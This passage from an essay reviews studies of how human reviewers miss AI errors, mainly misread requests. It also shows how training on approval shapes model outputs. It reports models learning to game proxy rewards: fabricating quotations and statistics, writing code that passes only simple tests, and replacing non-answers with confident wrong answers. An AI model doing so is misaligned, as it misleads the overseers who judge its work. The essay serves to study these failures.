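| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
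| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

An agent that lacks the goal usually fails to produce the required result, and the user may notice. An agent that lacks only the constraints finishes as often as one given both the goal and the constraints, but in this experiment every run it finished broke an unstated rule that the user cared about. This is partly because Huang and colleagues supplied tools that broke the rules and scored agents against restrictions the agents had never seen. The result is therefore weak evidence of how often agents break unstated rules in ordinary work.

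Asking for clarification would have helped agents with the visible gaps but hardly at all with the constraints. In three of the four harnesses, agents asked in only 8.5% to 10.7% of the incomplete runs on average, and in the fourth they asked in 26.6%. Nobody answered the questions, so Huang and colleagues estimated their value by giving each run that asked the success rate the same system had on the complete task. Estimated success rose by 24.1 points when the goal was missing and by about 3 points when the constraints were missing or ambiguous. The estimate is generous because it assumes that one question would recover all the missing information.

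### When the common guess is right

Users usually want a model to guess the common intention, because they leave things out expecting a competent helper to fill them in. If 95 owners in 100 mean the same thing by "duplicate customers", a model that asks everyone interrupts 100 people to spare five a wrong table. If an answer would settle the matter, a question is worth asking when answering it is less trouble for the owner than a wrong table, multiplied by the chance of a wrong guess. With the illustrative shares, that chance is 45%, so the question is worth asking if answering it is less than 45% as much trouble as a wrong table. When 95 owners in 100 agree, the limit falls to 5%.

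There is good evidence that models meet many requirements that prompts leave out. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) collected 60 requirements that people might have for code explanations, travel advice and product descriptions. It tested three models with prompts that each stated half of a task's requirements and measured how often the models met the rest. In 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. For format requirements, such as beginning with a summary, the share was 70.7%.

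For requirements that apply only under certain conditions, the figure was 22.9%. For example, a travel adviser should mention visas only to people crossing a border, and warn about the weather only when it is a problem. As the customer table would suggest, the model's default serves what most users want most of the time and is weakest on the needs of particular users in particular situations.

Yang and colleagues also found that defaults change between model versions. When OpenAI replaced the May 2024 version of GPT-4o with the August version, outputs became 48% less likely to be easy to skim unless the prompt asked for that. Across model updates, 5.9% of unstated requirements lost more than 20% in accuracy, almost twice the rate for stated ones. A default that matches what most users want today may therefore stop matching it after an update, and a user who never wrote the requirement down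 has little reason to check. Stating every requirement doesn't fully solve the problem, because the models followed each one less reliably as the list grew. The models in the study are now old, and the stronger ones were better at guessing unstated requirements.

A high success rating for a coding session doesn't show that the agent understood the request at first, because the session may have succeeded through the user's corrections. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of recorded sessions between programmers and coding agents, used a language model to rate how successful each session was, and 87.5% scored 50 or higher. But Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, cite the same collection for the finding that users pushed back in 41% of turns. A rating based on the transcript would also count a misreading as a success if the user never noticed it.

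Tang and colleagues studied 20,574 sessions, partly from that collection, and extracted 16,118 episodes in which a developer visibly objected to what the agent had done. The agent had misread the developer's intent in 27% of the episodes, and had attempted the right task but written faulty code in 18%. They describe the misreadings as mostly plausible ways of filling in an incomplete request. One agent, for example, took "pagination" to mean a page that keeps loading as the user scrolls, when the developer wanted numbered pages or something like them. The researchers attributed 44% of the misreadings to a gap in the developer's own request.

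Few of these episodes did lasting damage, and 90.5% led only to extra work and lost trust for the developer. Among episodes of any kind whose ending was logged, the developer had to object first in 91%, and the agent corrected itself unprompted in 3%. Tang and colleagues could count only what a developer complained about, so their figures leave out misreadings that nobody noticed. Anyone who opens the page can see that it scrolls endlessly, but the owner of the two-row customer table would have to remember Mia to notice the mistake.

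## How reviewers check work against what they expect

Suppose the shop owner asks a colleague to check the model's two-row table before it replaces the old one. The colleague also has the request, the line of code `drop_duplicates(subset=["email"])` and the model's report.

The reviewer reads the request first, but it doesn't define a duplicate customer. As she works out what the line of code does, she adopts its definition, that two rows with the same e-mail address are the same customer. She then looks for anything that departs from that definition, finds nothing, and approves the table.

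Her checks were sound, but she compared the output with an understanding of the task that she had taken from the output itself. She had therefore accepted the misreading before she checked anything. Noticing other errors would have depended less on that understanding. She would have noticed a crash whatever she thought a duplicate was, and a table that listed Ana twice would have contradicted her everyday idea of a duplicate.

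A small formula separates the two things that have to go right. Let a be the chance that a reviewer adopts the output's reading of the task, and c the chance that a reviewer who keeps the intended reading notices the conflict. Then

chance of catching a misreading = (1 − a) × c

With the invented values a = 0.6 and c = 0.75, the reviewer catches 30% of misreadings. Perfect attention to detail (c = 1) would raise that to only 40%, whereas lowering a, the chance that the reviewer adopts the work's reading, to 0.2 would raise it to 60%. So if reviewers often adopt the reading in front of them, telling them to be more careful won't help much. Whether they do is an empirical question, and the oldest evidence on it comes from outside software.

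### Wheels of fortune, engineers and Moses

*Anchoring* is starting a judgment from a value or answer one has already seen and adjusting too little away from it. Read the Sequences' *Anchoring and Adjustment* describes a well-known experiment in which people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median estimate was 45% among people who saw 65 and 25% among people who saw 10, although the wheel had nothing to do with the question. A reviewer has much better reasons to start from a model's answer, which does bear on the task and is often right.

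*Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974), which reports that experiment, describes anchoring mainly as a habit of numerical prediction. Someone who starts at 65% can move down a few points at a time and stop too early. But there is no halfway point between "same e-mail address" and "same person", so a reviewer either keeps the model's reading or drops it. Anchoring is therefore only an analogy for the colleague's review, though it shows how readily people use whatever is in front of them.

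Their findings on resemblance are more relevant here. They asked people to read short personality descriptions and judge the probability that each person was an engineer rather than a lawyer. They told one group that the descriptions came from 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and the other group the reverse. Both groups gave almost the same probabilities, apparently because they judged only how closely each description matched the stereotype of an engineer. One description, of a married man of high ability who was well liked by his colleagues, gave no clue to his profession. Both groups said 50% for him, although people who got no description correctly said 70% or 30%.

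If 70 of a model's 100 tables are right and the wrong ones are just as tidy, a reviewer should be 70% confident that a tidy table is right. A reviewer who judges by resemblance will feel surer the more the table looks like good work. This habit often works because tidiness is some evidence that a table is right when many wrong tables are messy.

Tversky and Kahneman also found that people are more confident in a prediction when the evidence is consistent. People trust a prediction of a student's final grade more if the first-year marks are all Bs than if they are a mixture of As and Cs. But evidence is often consistent because it is redundant, and several redundant pieces of evidence give less accurate predictions than the same number of independent ones. Tversky and Kahneman call the unwarranted confidence that comes from a good fit between prediction and evidence the "illusion of validity".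 They say it persists even in people who know why their predictions are unreliable, such as psychologists who conduct selection interviews.

The colleague's evidence is redundant in this sense because the code, the table and the report all follow from the same reading. Together they support that reading no better than the code alone. If she feels surer after checking all three, she is counting the same evidence three times.

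People often miss errors that they have the knowledge to catch. In 1981 Erickson and Mattson asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. Most people answer "two", including those who know that it was Noah. In the first experiment, which showed each sentence on a screen for five seconds, people missed such substitutions about 52% of the time, though it used only four misleading questions. When people instead verified the questions as statements in a printed booklet, the rate was about 27%. Checking seems to help, but people still miss many errors, and the change from a screen to a booklet may account for part of the difference. In later reading experiments, people missed a substituted name more often when it had more in common with the right one.

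"E-mail address" is similarly a near neighbour of "customer", since most customers have one address and most addresses belong to one customer. But Erickson and Mattson checked that their participants knew about Noah. The shop owner who overlooks Mia's absence is like those participants, because he knows her but doesn't use that knowledge. The colleague may never have heard of her. More time or better concentration could help the owner, but the colleague needs information that isn't in the code.

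In the two experiments of *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, people noticed the error in the Moses question more often when the font was hard to read. They also gave fewer correct answers to questions that contained no error. In both cases, the font made them trust their first association less. If that carries over to code, reviewers would scrutinize clean, idiomatic programs less than awkward ones. Making reviewers more suspicious in general would also lead them to reject more good work. They might, for example, send back the correct customer table, in which family@y appears twice.

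### Reviewers who know that a model wrote it

Reviewers could compensate by distrusting models. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners about how they judge pull requests (proposed code changes awaiting review) from people and from AI. Most said they start out trusting AI-written changes less and look more at the expertise of the person who prompted the model. But their technical reasons for stopping a review, and the range of checks they said they performed, were largely the same for both kinds of author. These are self-reports, and people who skim a change may not describe themselves as skimming.

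*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) used eye tracking to record what reviewers looked at when code was labeled as written by a language model. Twelve participants (37.5%) changed what they looked for. Those who trusted AI more expected few logical errors and concentrated on readability, naming and consistency with the rest of the project. One test manager expected more logical errors from people and more quality problems from AI. Participants who trusted AI less concentrated on whether the logic was correct.

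So what a reviewer expects of the author partly determines which errors the review can find. A trusting reviewer will check that the pandas line follows conventions, which it does. A distrustful reviewer will work through its logic, which is also correct if "customer" means "e-mail address". The distrustful reviewer is more likely to find the error, because working out what the code does to each row could lead them to ask whether Ben and Mia are one customer. But they have to doubt the model's understanding of the request as well as its programming.

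### Reviews that start from a model's comments

The best controlled evidence on attention comes from an experiment in which the model reviewed code rather than writing it. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, planted 48 problems in 12 small programs, six in Java and six in Python. They collected reviews from 29 developers with an average of 11 years of programming experience. Depending on the condition, the developers started with no review, a review by ChatGPT (then running on GPT-4), or a review that named every planted problem and that the researchers presented as machine-written. Each condition had 24 reviews of the same programs.

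| | No review supplied | ChatGPT's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems reported, average | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted problems found, median | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Distinct lines commented on, all reviewers together | 484 | 371 | 407 |

Developers who started from ChatGPT's review reported more problems than those who started without one, but they found no more of the planted ones. ChatGPT's reviews had named 42% of the planted problems on average, so the developers added few. They mostly commented on the lines that ChatGPT had mentioned, while developers who started without a review commented on more of the code. ChatGPT missed a planted fault that made one program use base 8 instead of base 16 when converting numbers to hexadecimal, and a reviewer who stays near ChatGPT's comments is likely to miss it too.

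The additional problems were also less serious. Two outside developers rated severity from 1 to 3, giving the planted problems an average of 2.2, the extra ones that people found unaided 1.8, and the extra ones that ChatGPT found 1.6. Developers who were given reviews saved no time, because they still read the code to check each comment. There is little sign that they accepted comments blindly, but they spent their effort checking the listed problems instead of looking for others.

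The experiment is small, and its finding of "no difference" is imprecise. Tufano and colleagues' regression estimate is compatible with ChatGPT's review either halving or doubling the odds of finding a planted problem. Most of the planted problems concerned maintainability, such as duplicated code, rather than wrong results. Tufano and colleagues left out bugs that would crash the program, because reviewers would spot them too easily and authors would be unlikely to submit them. The models are also old. Participants received a description of what each program should do, which is a more important limitation for studying misreadings. The experiment can therefore show that a model's comments steer attention, but not how often reviewers accept code that does the wrong task.

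Observing programmers at work shows more of their ordinary process. In *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Zhou, Saghi and colleagues (2026) observed 14 student and professional developers, who thought aloud as they worked on their own projects for an hour each. The researchers divided the sessions into 2,013 actions, such as editing a file or pasting a suggestion, and labelled an action as biased if it fitted one of 15 categories of cognitive bias. They also surveyed 22 other developers about how common and harmful such behaviour is.

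The study's abstract gives 56.4% as the share of biased actions that involved a language model, but the counts in the full text show that it is the share of actions involving a model that had at least one bias label (456 of 808). Actions involving a model made up 46% of the 983 biased actions. Of the 1,205 actions that did not involve a model, 527, or 44%, had a bias label. Biased actions were about 13 percentage points more common when a model was involved, but they were common without one.

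These percentages are based on the researchers' judgments of how developers were deciding, not on how often developers missed errors, and a biased decision can turn out well. The study's closest measure of outcomes is the *reversal*, an action that the developer later undid, redid or discarded. Among actions that involved a model, developers reversed 29.8% of the biased ones and 29.5% overall, so the bias label hardly predicted reversals. But reversals, like Tang and colleagues' count of developers' objections, leave out misreadings that nobody noticed.

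The individual cases show more clearly how people decide to stop checking. One developer building a dashboard asked ChatGPT for a complete solution and pasted in the code without reviewing it. When it failed, he did the same with another tool, and after seven minutes he accepted a version because it ran without errors. Zhou and colleagues labelled 102 actions as a preference for an automated system's suggestion without evidence that it was better, a category close to automation bias.

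### What gets through

These tendencies affect some errors more than others. Suppose a model produces 100 outputs, of which 70 are right, 10 crash, 10 are over-literal and 10 are misreadings. The reviewer approves all the right ones and catches every crash, 80% of the over-literal errors and 30% of the misreadings.

| Kind of output | Produced | Caught | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 70 | 0 | 70 |
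| Crash | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Over-literal | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Misreading | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| All | 100 | 21 | 79 |

The review cuts the share of wrong outputs from 30% to about 11% (9 of 79). But misreadings made up only a third of the model's errors before the review, and they make up seven of the nine that remain.

Review multiplies the ratio between any two kinds of error by the ratio of their miss rates. Reviewers here miss 70% of misreadings and 20% of over-literal errors, so review multiplies the ratio of misreadings to over-literal errors by 3.5. If reviewers caught 80% of both, four of the original errors would survive, and only two would be misreadings. If the model instead made 24 crashes, three over-literal errors and three misreadings, and reviewers missed the same shares as before, fewer than three errors would survive on average, but misreadings would still outnumber over-literal errors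 by 3.5 to 1.

The catch rates are assumptions, and none of the studies above measured them. Most surviving errors will be misreadings only if the gap between the rates is large and the model makes a reasonable number of misreadings. If a model almost never misunderstood its users but was often too literal, most of the errors these reviewers missed could be over-literal ones.

A reviewer's own experience would be a poor guide to how often the model makes each kind of error. The reviewer in the table sees 21 errors, of which 10 are crashes, eight are over-literal and three are misreadings. Misreadings would seem to be a seventh of the model's mistakes, but they are a third. Someone who has caught hundreds of crashes and over-literal results can reasonably feel practised at catching a model's errors, yet have had little practice with the errors that get through.

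A second human reviewer helps only if they view the task differently from the first. If the second reviewer's chance of catching each error is independent of the first's, the seven misreadings fall to 4.9 on average and the two over-literal errors to 0.4. But if both reviewers take their definition of a duplicate from the same line of pandas code, the second may catch no further misreadings.

Rejecting good work changes the figures less. If the reviewer also rejected five correct outputs, the approved set would shrink to 74, and the nine errors would make up about 12% of it. That mistake mainly burdens the people who have to redo the work.

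### What happened when companies merged more code

If reviewers miss many errors in a model's work, companies that merge much more of it should eventually notice. The most detailed test so far is *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a case study of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By the end of the study, the average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025, and about 90% of them were labeled as AI-written.

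Human review did not keep up with the number of pull requests, which grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an automated review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to about 21%. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without commenting.

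A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read it carefully, since a good change may need no comment. But the fall in comments is what we would expect if more reviewers were stopping as soon as nothing looked wrong.

Even so, the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change declined slightly. Developers who submitted AI-labelled changes were also no more likely to open a bug fix in the same project within one or two weeks than to open a new feature. These results are evidence against the view that AI-written code is full of serious faults that reviewers approve. If many of the extra changes had broken the product, someone would have reversed them.

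Revert rates are much weaker evidence about misreadings. A team reverts a change after someone notices a problem, and a shop owner who hasn't noticed that Mia is missing from the customer list has no reason to revert anything. He and colleagues say that their measures miss defects, incidents and effects on maintainability, that the label may favour safer changes, and that a growing volume of pull requests dilutes the share of reverts. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests, but without records of the reported faults, He and colleagues could not tell whether the fixes repaired old code or new. A flat revert rate could mean that the model makes few mistakes, that reviews never caught much, or that nobody has found the mistakes yet.

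In the filter example, suppose 32 of the 100 outputs skip human review at random, as 32% did at this company, while automatic tests still stop every crash. Roughly 4.6 over-literal errors and 8 misreadings would then get through, instead of 2 and 7. Misreadings increase less because reviewers were catching few of them. If users notice and report over-literal errors, a company that skips some reviews should see more reverts, but this one did not. Either its automated reviewers caught such errors or there were fewer of them than the example assumes.

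Reviewers who did look at AI-written changes were not obviously more lenient. In He and colleagues' data, the labelled pull requests received about 9% more human comments than others by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size, and took about 20% longer from first review to merging. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-written code, but He and colleagues found no increase in rounds. More discussion could mean that reviewers were more careful or that the code needed more correction. Neither study shows how many errors remained.

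Estimates of how often pull requests get reviewed depend on how researchers count. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that most AI-generated pull requests in a large GitHub collection received no review, and that other AI agents did much of the reviewing that took place. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people made with AI closed without an explicit review. But when Agarwal and colleagues calculated a rate for each project, so that the largest projects would not dominate the result, the typical project merged almost nothing without review, whoever wrote it.

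*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations. Someone other than the pull request's author reviewed about 80% of those with no trace of AI, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with such traces. The gap disappeared when the figures were weighted by contributor, so it may reflect a few prolific people more than a general habit of reviewing AI-assisted work less often.

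Agarwal and colleagues found that projects that merged some changes without review skipped it for 25% of agents' bug fixes, 41% of their restructuring of existing code and 69% of their changes to tests. The rates for human authors were between about 8% and 14%. When tests go unreviewed, people often don't see the part of the change that could contain a written statement of how the model understood the task. Skipping their review still looks like a sensible way to save time, since a bad test can't break the product directly.

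*More Code, Less Reuse* (Huang, Jaisri and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to comparing a defect with reviewers' reactions to it. The researchers measured how closely the new functions in each pull request resembled functions the project already had. In one Python project, the average score for the most redundant function in a pull request was 0.287 for agents and 0.153 for people. They then used a program to classify the emotions in review comments from many Python projects. Comments on agents' work were more often neutral, joyful or sad than comments on human work, and less often showed anger, disgust, fear or surprise. The researchers conclude that plausible-looking code hides its redundancy from reviewers.

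That explanation is possible, but the study doesn't test it. The redundancy figures come from one project and the comments from many, and the researchers didn't check whether reviewers noticed the redundant code. A reviewer can point out a duplicated function politely, and people may be less inclined to get angry with a program than with a colleague. The classifier learned from general English and may misread technical remarks, as the researchers acknowledge. Duplicated code makes later maintenance harder but isn't necessarily an error, so even a reviewer who saw it might have let it pass.

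A direct measure of what reviewers miss would start from errors known to have escaped review. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, took bugs that developers fixed after merging and traced them to the pull requests that introduced them. The best AI reviewer they tested found 64.2% of these bugs and 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught before merging, which suggests that the bugs people miss are harder to find in general. The collection still includes only bugs that somebody eventually noticed and reported.

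## What happens when models are trained on approval

A reviewer who misses an error lets through one bad output. If developers then train a model on reviewers' judgments, the reviewers' blind spots influence all of the model's later outputs.

### Three rewards

Wen and colleagues, who gave their reviewers three minutes for a passage question and ten for a program, distinguish three measures of how good an output is:

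- *True correctness*, written R*, is what the developers want. Measuring it takes several unhurried experts or a long list of tests, which is too expensive for large-scale training.
- *Human judgment* is what one person with limited time says about the output.
- The proxy reward is the score used in training, usually a reward model's.

For the shop owner's table, true correctness depends on whether the table includes each person's newest row. Human judgment is whether the colleague approves the table, and the proxy reward is a reward model's prediction of how someone like her would judge it.

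Sometimes a model exploits a weakness in the proxy that people don't share. Wen and colleagues mention a summarising model trained on ROUGE, which scores a summary by the words it shares with a reference summary. The model scored well with barely readable summaries, which anyone who read a few would have rejected. But a reward model also learns people's weaknesses from their ratings, such as a liking for tidy answers, and a wrong answer that exploits one of those gets past human reviewers too. Developers who spot-check a few outputs may then think the model has improved.

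### What approval rewards

In the earlier filter example, the reviewer approved every right output, no crashes, 20% of the over-literal errors and 70% of the misreadings. If developers used these approval rates as the reward, turning a crash into a misreading would raise the expected reward by 0.7, but turning a misreading into a right output would raise it by only 0.3.

If training turns all 30 errors into misreadings, the reviewer approves 21 of them, and total approvals rise from 79 to 91. The model still gets 70 outputs right. The share of approved work that is wrong rises from 11% to 23%, and the false acceptance rate rises from 30% (9 of 30) to 70% (21 of 30). The reviewer still catches each kind of error as often as before.

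This is a worst case. A right output earns the highest reward of all, so the model might simply learn to be right. Whether it does depends on what it can already produce. Preference training commonly rewards a high score and penalises the model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. If such training worked perfectly, it would change the probability of each output for a given request as follows:

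new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. With β = 0.25, training multiplies the relative weight of a crash by 1, an over-literal error by 2.2, a misreading by 16.4 and a right output by 54.6. The last two rows of the table apply these weights to two invented situations. In one, the model always gets 70 requests right and always gets the other 30 wrong, so training can only exchange one error for another on those 30. In the other, the model produces the original mixture of outputs on every request.

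| | Right | Misreadings | Other errors | Approved | Wrong share of approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70 | 10 | 20 | 79 | 11% |
| All errors become misreadings | 70 | 30 | 0 | 91 | 23% |
| 30 requests out of reach | 70 | 25.1 | 4.9 | 88.2 | 21% |
| Every request within reach | 95.1 | 4.1 | 0.8 | 98.1 | 3% |

So the same reviewer, with the same blind spots, can make the approved work much worse or much better. Training on approval makes the right output more common if the model sometimes gets a request right, but otherwise it favours the wrong output that looks best. In both of the last two rows, misreadings make up about five in six of the remaining errors, compared with one in three before training, so training on approval reliably changes the form of the errors whether or not it reduces their number.

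In the formula, an output becomes more common because reviewers approved it, and no term represents what the model knows or wants. All of this can therefore happen without any intention to deceive.

### Convincing wrong answers

Wen and colleagues tested this with two seven-billion-parameter language models. A version of Llama 2 answered questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and writing an argument for its choice. DeepSeek-Coder wrote Python programs for algorithm problems. The researchers fine-tuned both models on good examples, then trained them further to maximize a proxy reward.

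The experiment with the passages used two reward models. The task-specific one was trained to imitate people's judgments of answers and arguments of this kind. The general one was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users ask a question and compare two models' answers.

For programs, the researchers had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they used a rule based on how reviewers in their pilot study had worked. A program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem. In the main study, this reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' judgments, almost as high as the correlation between one evaluator and another (0.63). The evaluators' judgments matched actual correctness less closely, with a correlation of only 0.49.

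The researchers then hired people to judge the outputs. For the passages, these were 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. For the programs, they were 10 students of computing or electronic engineering, who could run their own tests. For each task, the evaluators judged answers to 250 questions from the model before and after training on the proxy. They didn't know which version they were judging, and nobody saw the same question twice.

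| | Passages, task-specific reward | Passages, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval, points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False acceptance rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The evaluators' error rate counts rejected right answers as well as accepted wrong ones. Random guessing would give an error rate of 50%, so the evaluators who judged the model trained on the task-specific reward did worse than chance. Wen and colleagues calculated the false acceptance rate only on questions that both the earlier and later versions of the model got wrong, so harder questions can't explain the rise. Evaluators accepted the later version's wrong answers more often than the earlier version's wrong answers to the same questions.

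Carelessness doesn't explain the rise in errors either. Evaluators used their full three minutes on passages written both before and after the model's training. They spent slightly longer on the programs written after training (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. The error rate rose for 71% to 90% of the evaluators, depending on the set-up, so the result did not come from a few gullible people.

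The time limits matter, though. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, very roughly 3,750 words, which takes about 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. Evaluators had three minutes, so they had to rely on the model's argument. The programmers had more time and could test the code, and their false acceptance rate was lower both before and after training. Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limits or the evaluators' skill, so their rates describe hurried generalists and students.

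### How the errors changed

Before training on the proxy, the passage model often undermined its own wrong answers. In one case it argued for option A and ended up defending option B. After training, its arguments were more consistent, and it was better at inventing evidence. On a question about the effects of redirecting money to open-access journals, which are free to read, both versions chose the wrong answer. The earlier version gave a general argument, while the later one invented quotations full of dollar amounts, and an evaluator wrote that the statistics showed the answer was correct.

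The programs changed in a similar direction. Evaluators often began by looking for lines that might crash on unusual input. In one problem, a cinema clerk has to give change to a queue of customers. The earlier model's program read the banknotes of the two previous customers without checking that there were two, and evaluators easily spotted the mistake. The later model's program included that check but was still wrong. It passed all five tests the evaluators wrote, and they accepted it.

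In another pair of wrong programs, the earlier one passed 58.3% of the full tests and the later one only 26.8%. The evaluators rejected the better program because it failed their first test, and accepted the worse one because it passed every test they wrote. The model that wrote the worse program had been rewarded in training for passing two simple tests, and the evaluators' tests were simple too.

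The later programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so the evaluators found the logic harder to follow and relied on tests instead. This doesn't fit the common picture in which faulty code gets through because it looks clean and idiomatic. When reviewers mostly run small tests, approval favours code that passes small tests, and appearance matters less. Reviewers who mostly read code would presumably encourage a different kind of error.

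To test whether the proxy rewards caused this, Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness. They rewarded the passage model only for choosing the right answer, and the programming model only for passing every test. On 160 of the 250 questions, correctness rose, while human approval rose only slightly or fell. False acceptance increased much less than it had under the proxy rewards. Errors therefore became more convincing because the models were optimised for a score that wrong outputs could earn, not because of strong optimisation alone.

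The passage half of this control is less informative than it looks. The reward depended only on the chosen answer, so it did not encourage better arguments. Evaluators often found the arguments unconvincing and marked themselves unsure. The programming half is a fairer comparison because it mainly replaced a short test list with a long one. In that half, the evaluators' confidence also became a better guide to whether a program was right.

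Wen and colleagues call the effect "unintended sophistry", meaning that the developers did not intend it. They also tried to detect it with a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a model's internal state. Such probes had almost perfectly recognised flawed code from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to sabotage its work. On the approval-trained model, the probe did little better than guessing. That model's internal state may still have held signs of its errors, since the probe had learned from a different kind of example. The classifiers that Gros and Devanbu trained on faulty model-written code did find signs of errors in a model's internal state.

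### When the right answer is out of reach

The most serious objection to these results concerns the training itself. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) report finding problems in the study's published code when they set out to build on it. In the passage task, the code cut every story off after 482 tokens. When they asked GPT-4o whether the shortened stories still contained enough to settle the questions, it answered no for about 86% to 88% of them. The reward model received only the question, the two answers and the argument, not the story.

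So in most cases the model couldn't work out the right answer, and the reward model had nothing to check the answer against. Training could improve only the argument. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training, their models answered about 98% of the questions with the same letter. This is the row in the table above where the requests are out of reach.

They then let both the model and the reward model see the whole story. They also switched to the newer Llama 3.1, which can handle longer texts, and had the model give its reasoning before its answer. With the general reward model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it had started at about 52% and ended at about 50%. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from showing the whole story to both the model and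 the reward model.

Chandna and colleagues conclude that reward hacking, meaning a high score on the proxy at the expense of the real goal, had disappeared even in the run with shortened stories. This conclusion depends partly on their definition, which requires the proxy reward to rise while accuracy falls. Wen and colleagues' hypothesis requires only that approval rises without a matching gain in correctness, so a run whose score rises while its accuracy stays near chance could still fit it.

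The new experiment also had no human evaluators, so Chandna and colleagues could not measure whether people would accept the remaining 28% of wrong answers more or less often than before, which is the measurement that matters most for plausible errors. They reran only one of the three set-ups and made just a few exploratory checks on the programming task. Those checks found that the code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. It had also limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense code that evaluators found hard to read. Either problem could have inflated the programming result, but nobody has shown by how much.

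The first author of the original study told Chandna and colleagues that human judges in earlier research had also worked without the whole story. They reply that those judges had other ways to check an argument. The original set-up is hard to defend as a description of ordinary training, because a developer who has the story can include it.

It fits an underspecified request better. Neither the model nor the colleague could tell from the owner's request that Ben and Mia were different customers, just as the passage model and its scorer could not learn how the stories ended. If developers trained the model on many such approvals, they would reward the interpretation that reviewers find most natural, and the model would get better at producing the two-row table.

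A larger model could work out more answers, which should help. But *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, a report from the research organisation FAR.AI on models of up to 405 billion parameters, points out that a more capable reward model could also reproduce a fallible rater's blind spots more faithfully. A seven-billion-parameter experiment is a poor guide to which effect is stronger.

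### Wrong answers where there used to be none

Wen and colleagues compared wrong answers with other wrong answers, but training can also turn a non-answer into a wrong answer, which changes what reviewers see even more. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) examined this in 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*. They gave the models additions, anagrams, questions about cities, science questions and practical tasks such as reformatting data, with 15 wordings for each kind. They sorted about 4.2 million responses into correct, incorrect and *avoidant*, where the model did not answer.

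The larger and more heavily tuned models were correct more often. Avoidance fell sharply and almost disappeared in GPT-4, but wrong answers replaced much of it. In an invented example, an early model gives 20 correct answers, 60 non-answers and 20 wrong ones, and a later model gives 50, 5 and 45. The later model is far more useful, but wrong answers make up nine tenths of its failures, compared with a quarter for the early model, so a user can no longer recognise most failures by the lack of an answer.

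Early models avoided more questions, but many of their non-answers were irrelevant text that a reader could not interpret as an answer, not admissions that they did not know. Later models said more often that they did not know, which Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues count as progress, but not often enough to make up for the overall drop in avoidance. As questions became harder, the later models got more of them wrong but did not avoid many more.

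The study doesn't show that human approval alone caused this shift. It compared six BLOOM models before and after tuning, and BLOOM's developers had tuned them on collections of example tasks, without human ratings. Three LLaMA 2 pairs did involve human feedback. Teaching a model to answer whatever it is asked may produce much of the shift, even without raters who prefer an answer to a refusal. But the researchers note that tuning has usually penalised answers that hedge, and one developer explicitly aimed for a model that was never evasive.

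In a second study, people judged whether the models' outputs were correct, incorrect or avoidant, or said they were unsure. They reliably caught wrong answers only for easy additions and for a wider range of anagrams. Anyone can check whether "ngiotuq" unscrambles to "quoting" by counting letters, but checking which is the largest city within 98 kilometres of Altea, Spain, takes a map and a list of populations. People could tell that a question was hard, but they did not reject more of the answers to hard questions, even though more of those answers were wrong.

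This result separates two reasons why a reviewer might miss an error. The wrong city gets through because checking it takes more effort than most people will make, not because it is especially well disguised. Most of the participants were non-experts working for £9 an hour, so a geographer would presumably have done better on the cities. The models were also old. The newest were 2023 versions of GPT-4, and the researchers excluded models that use tools or long chains of reasoning. In a separate document, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues list dozens of similar failures in later models, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but these anecdotes can't show how common the failures are.

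### Invented citations

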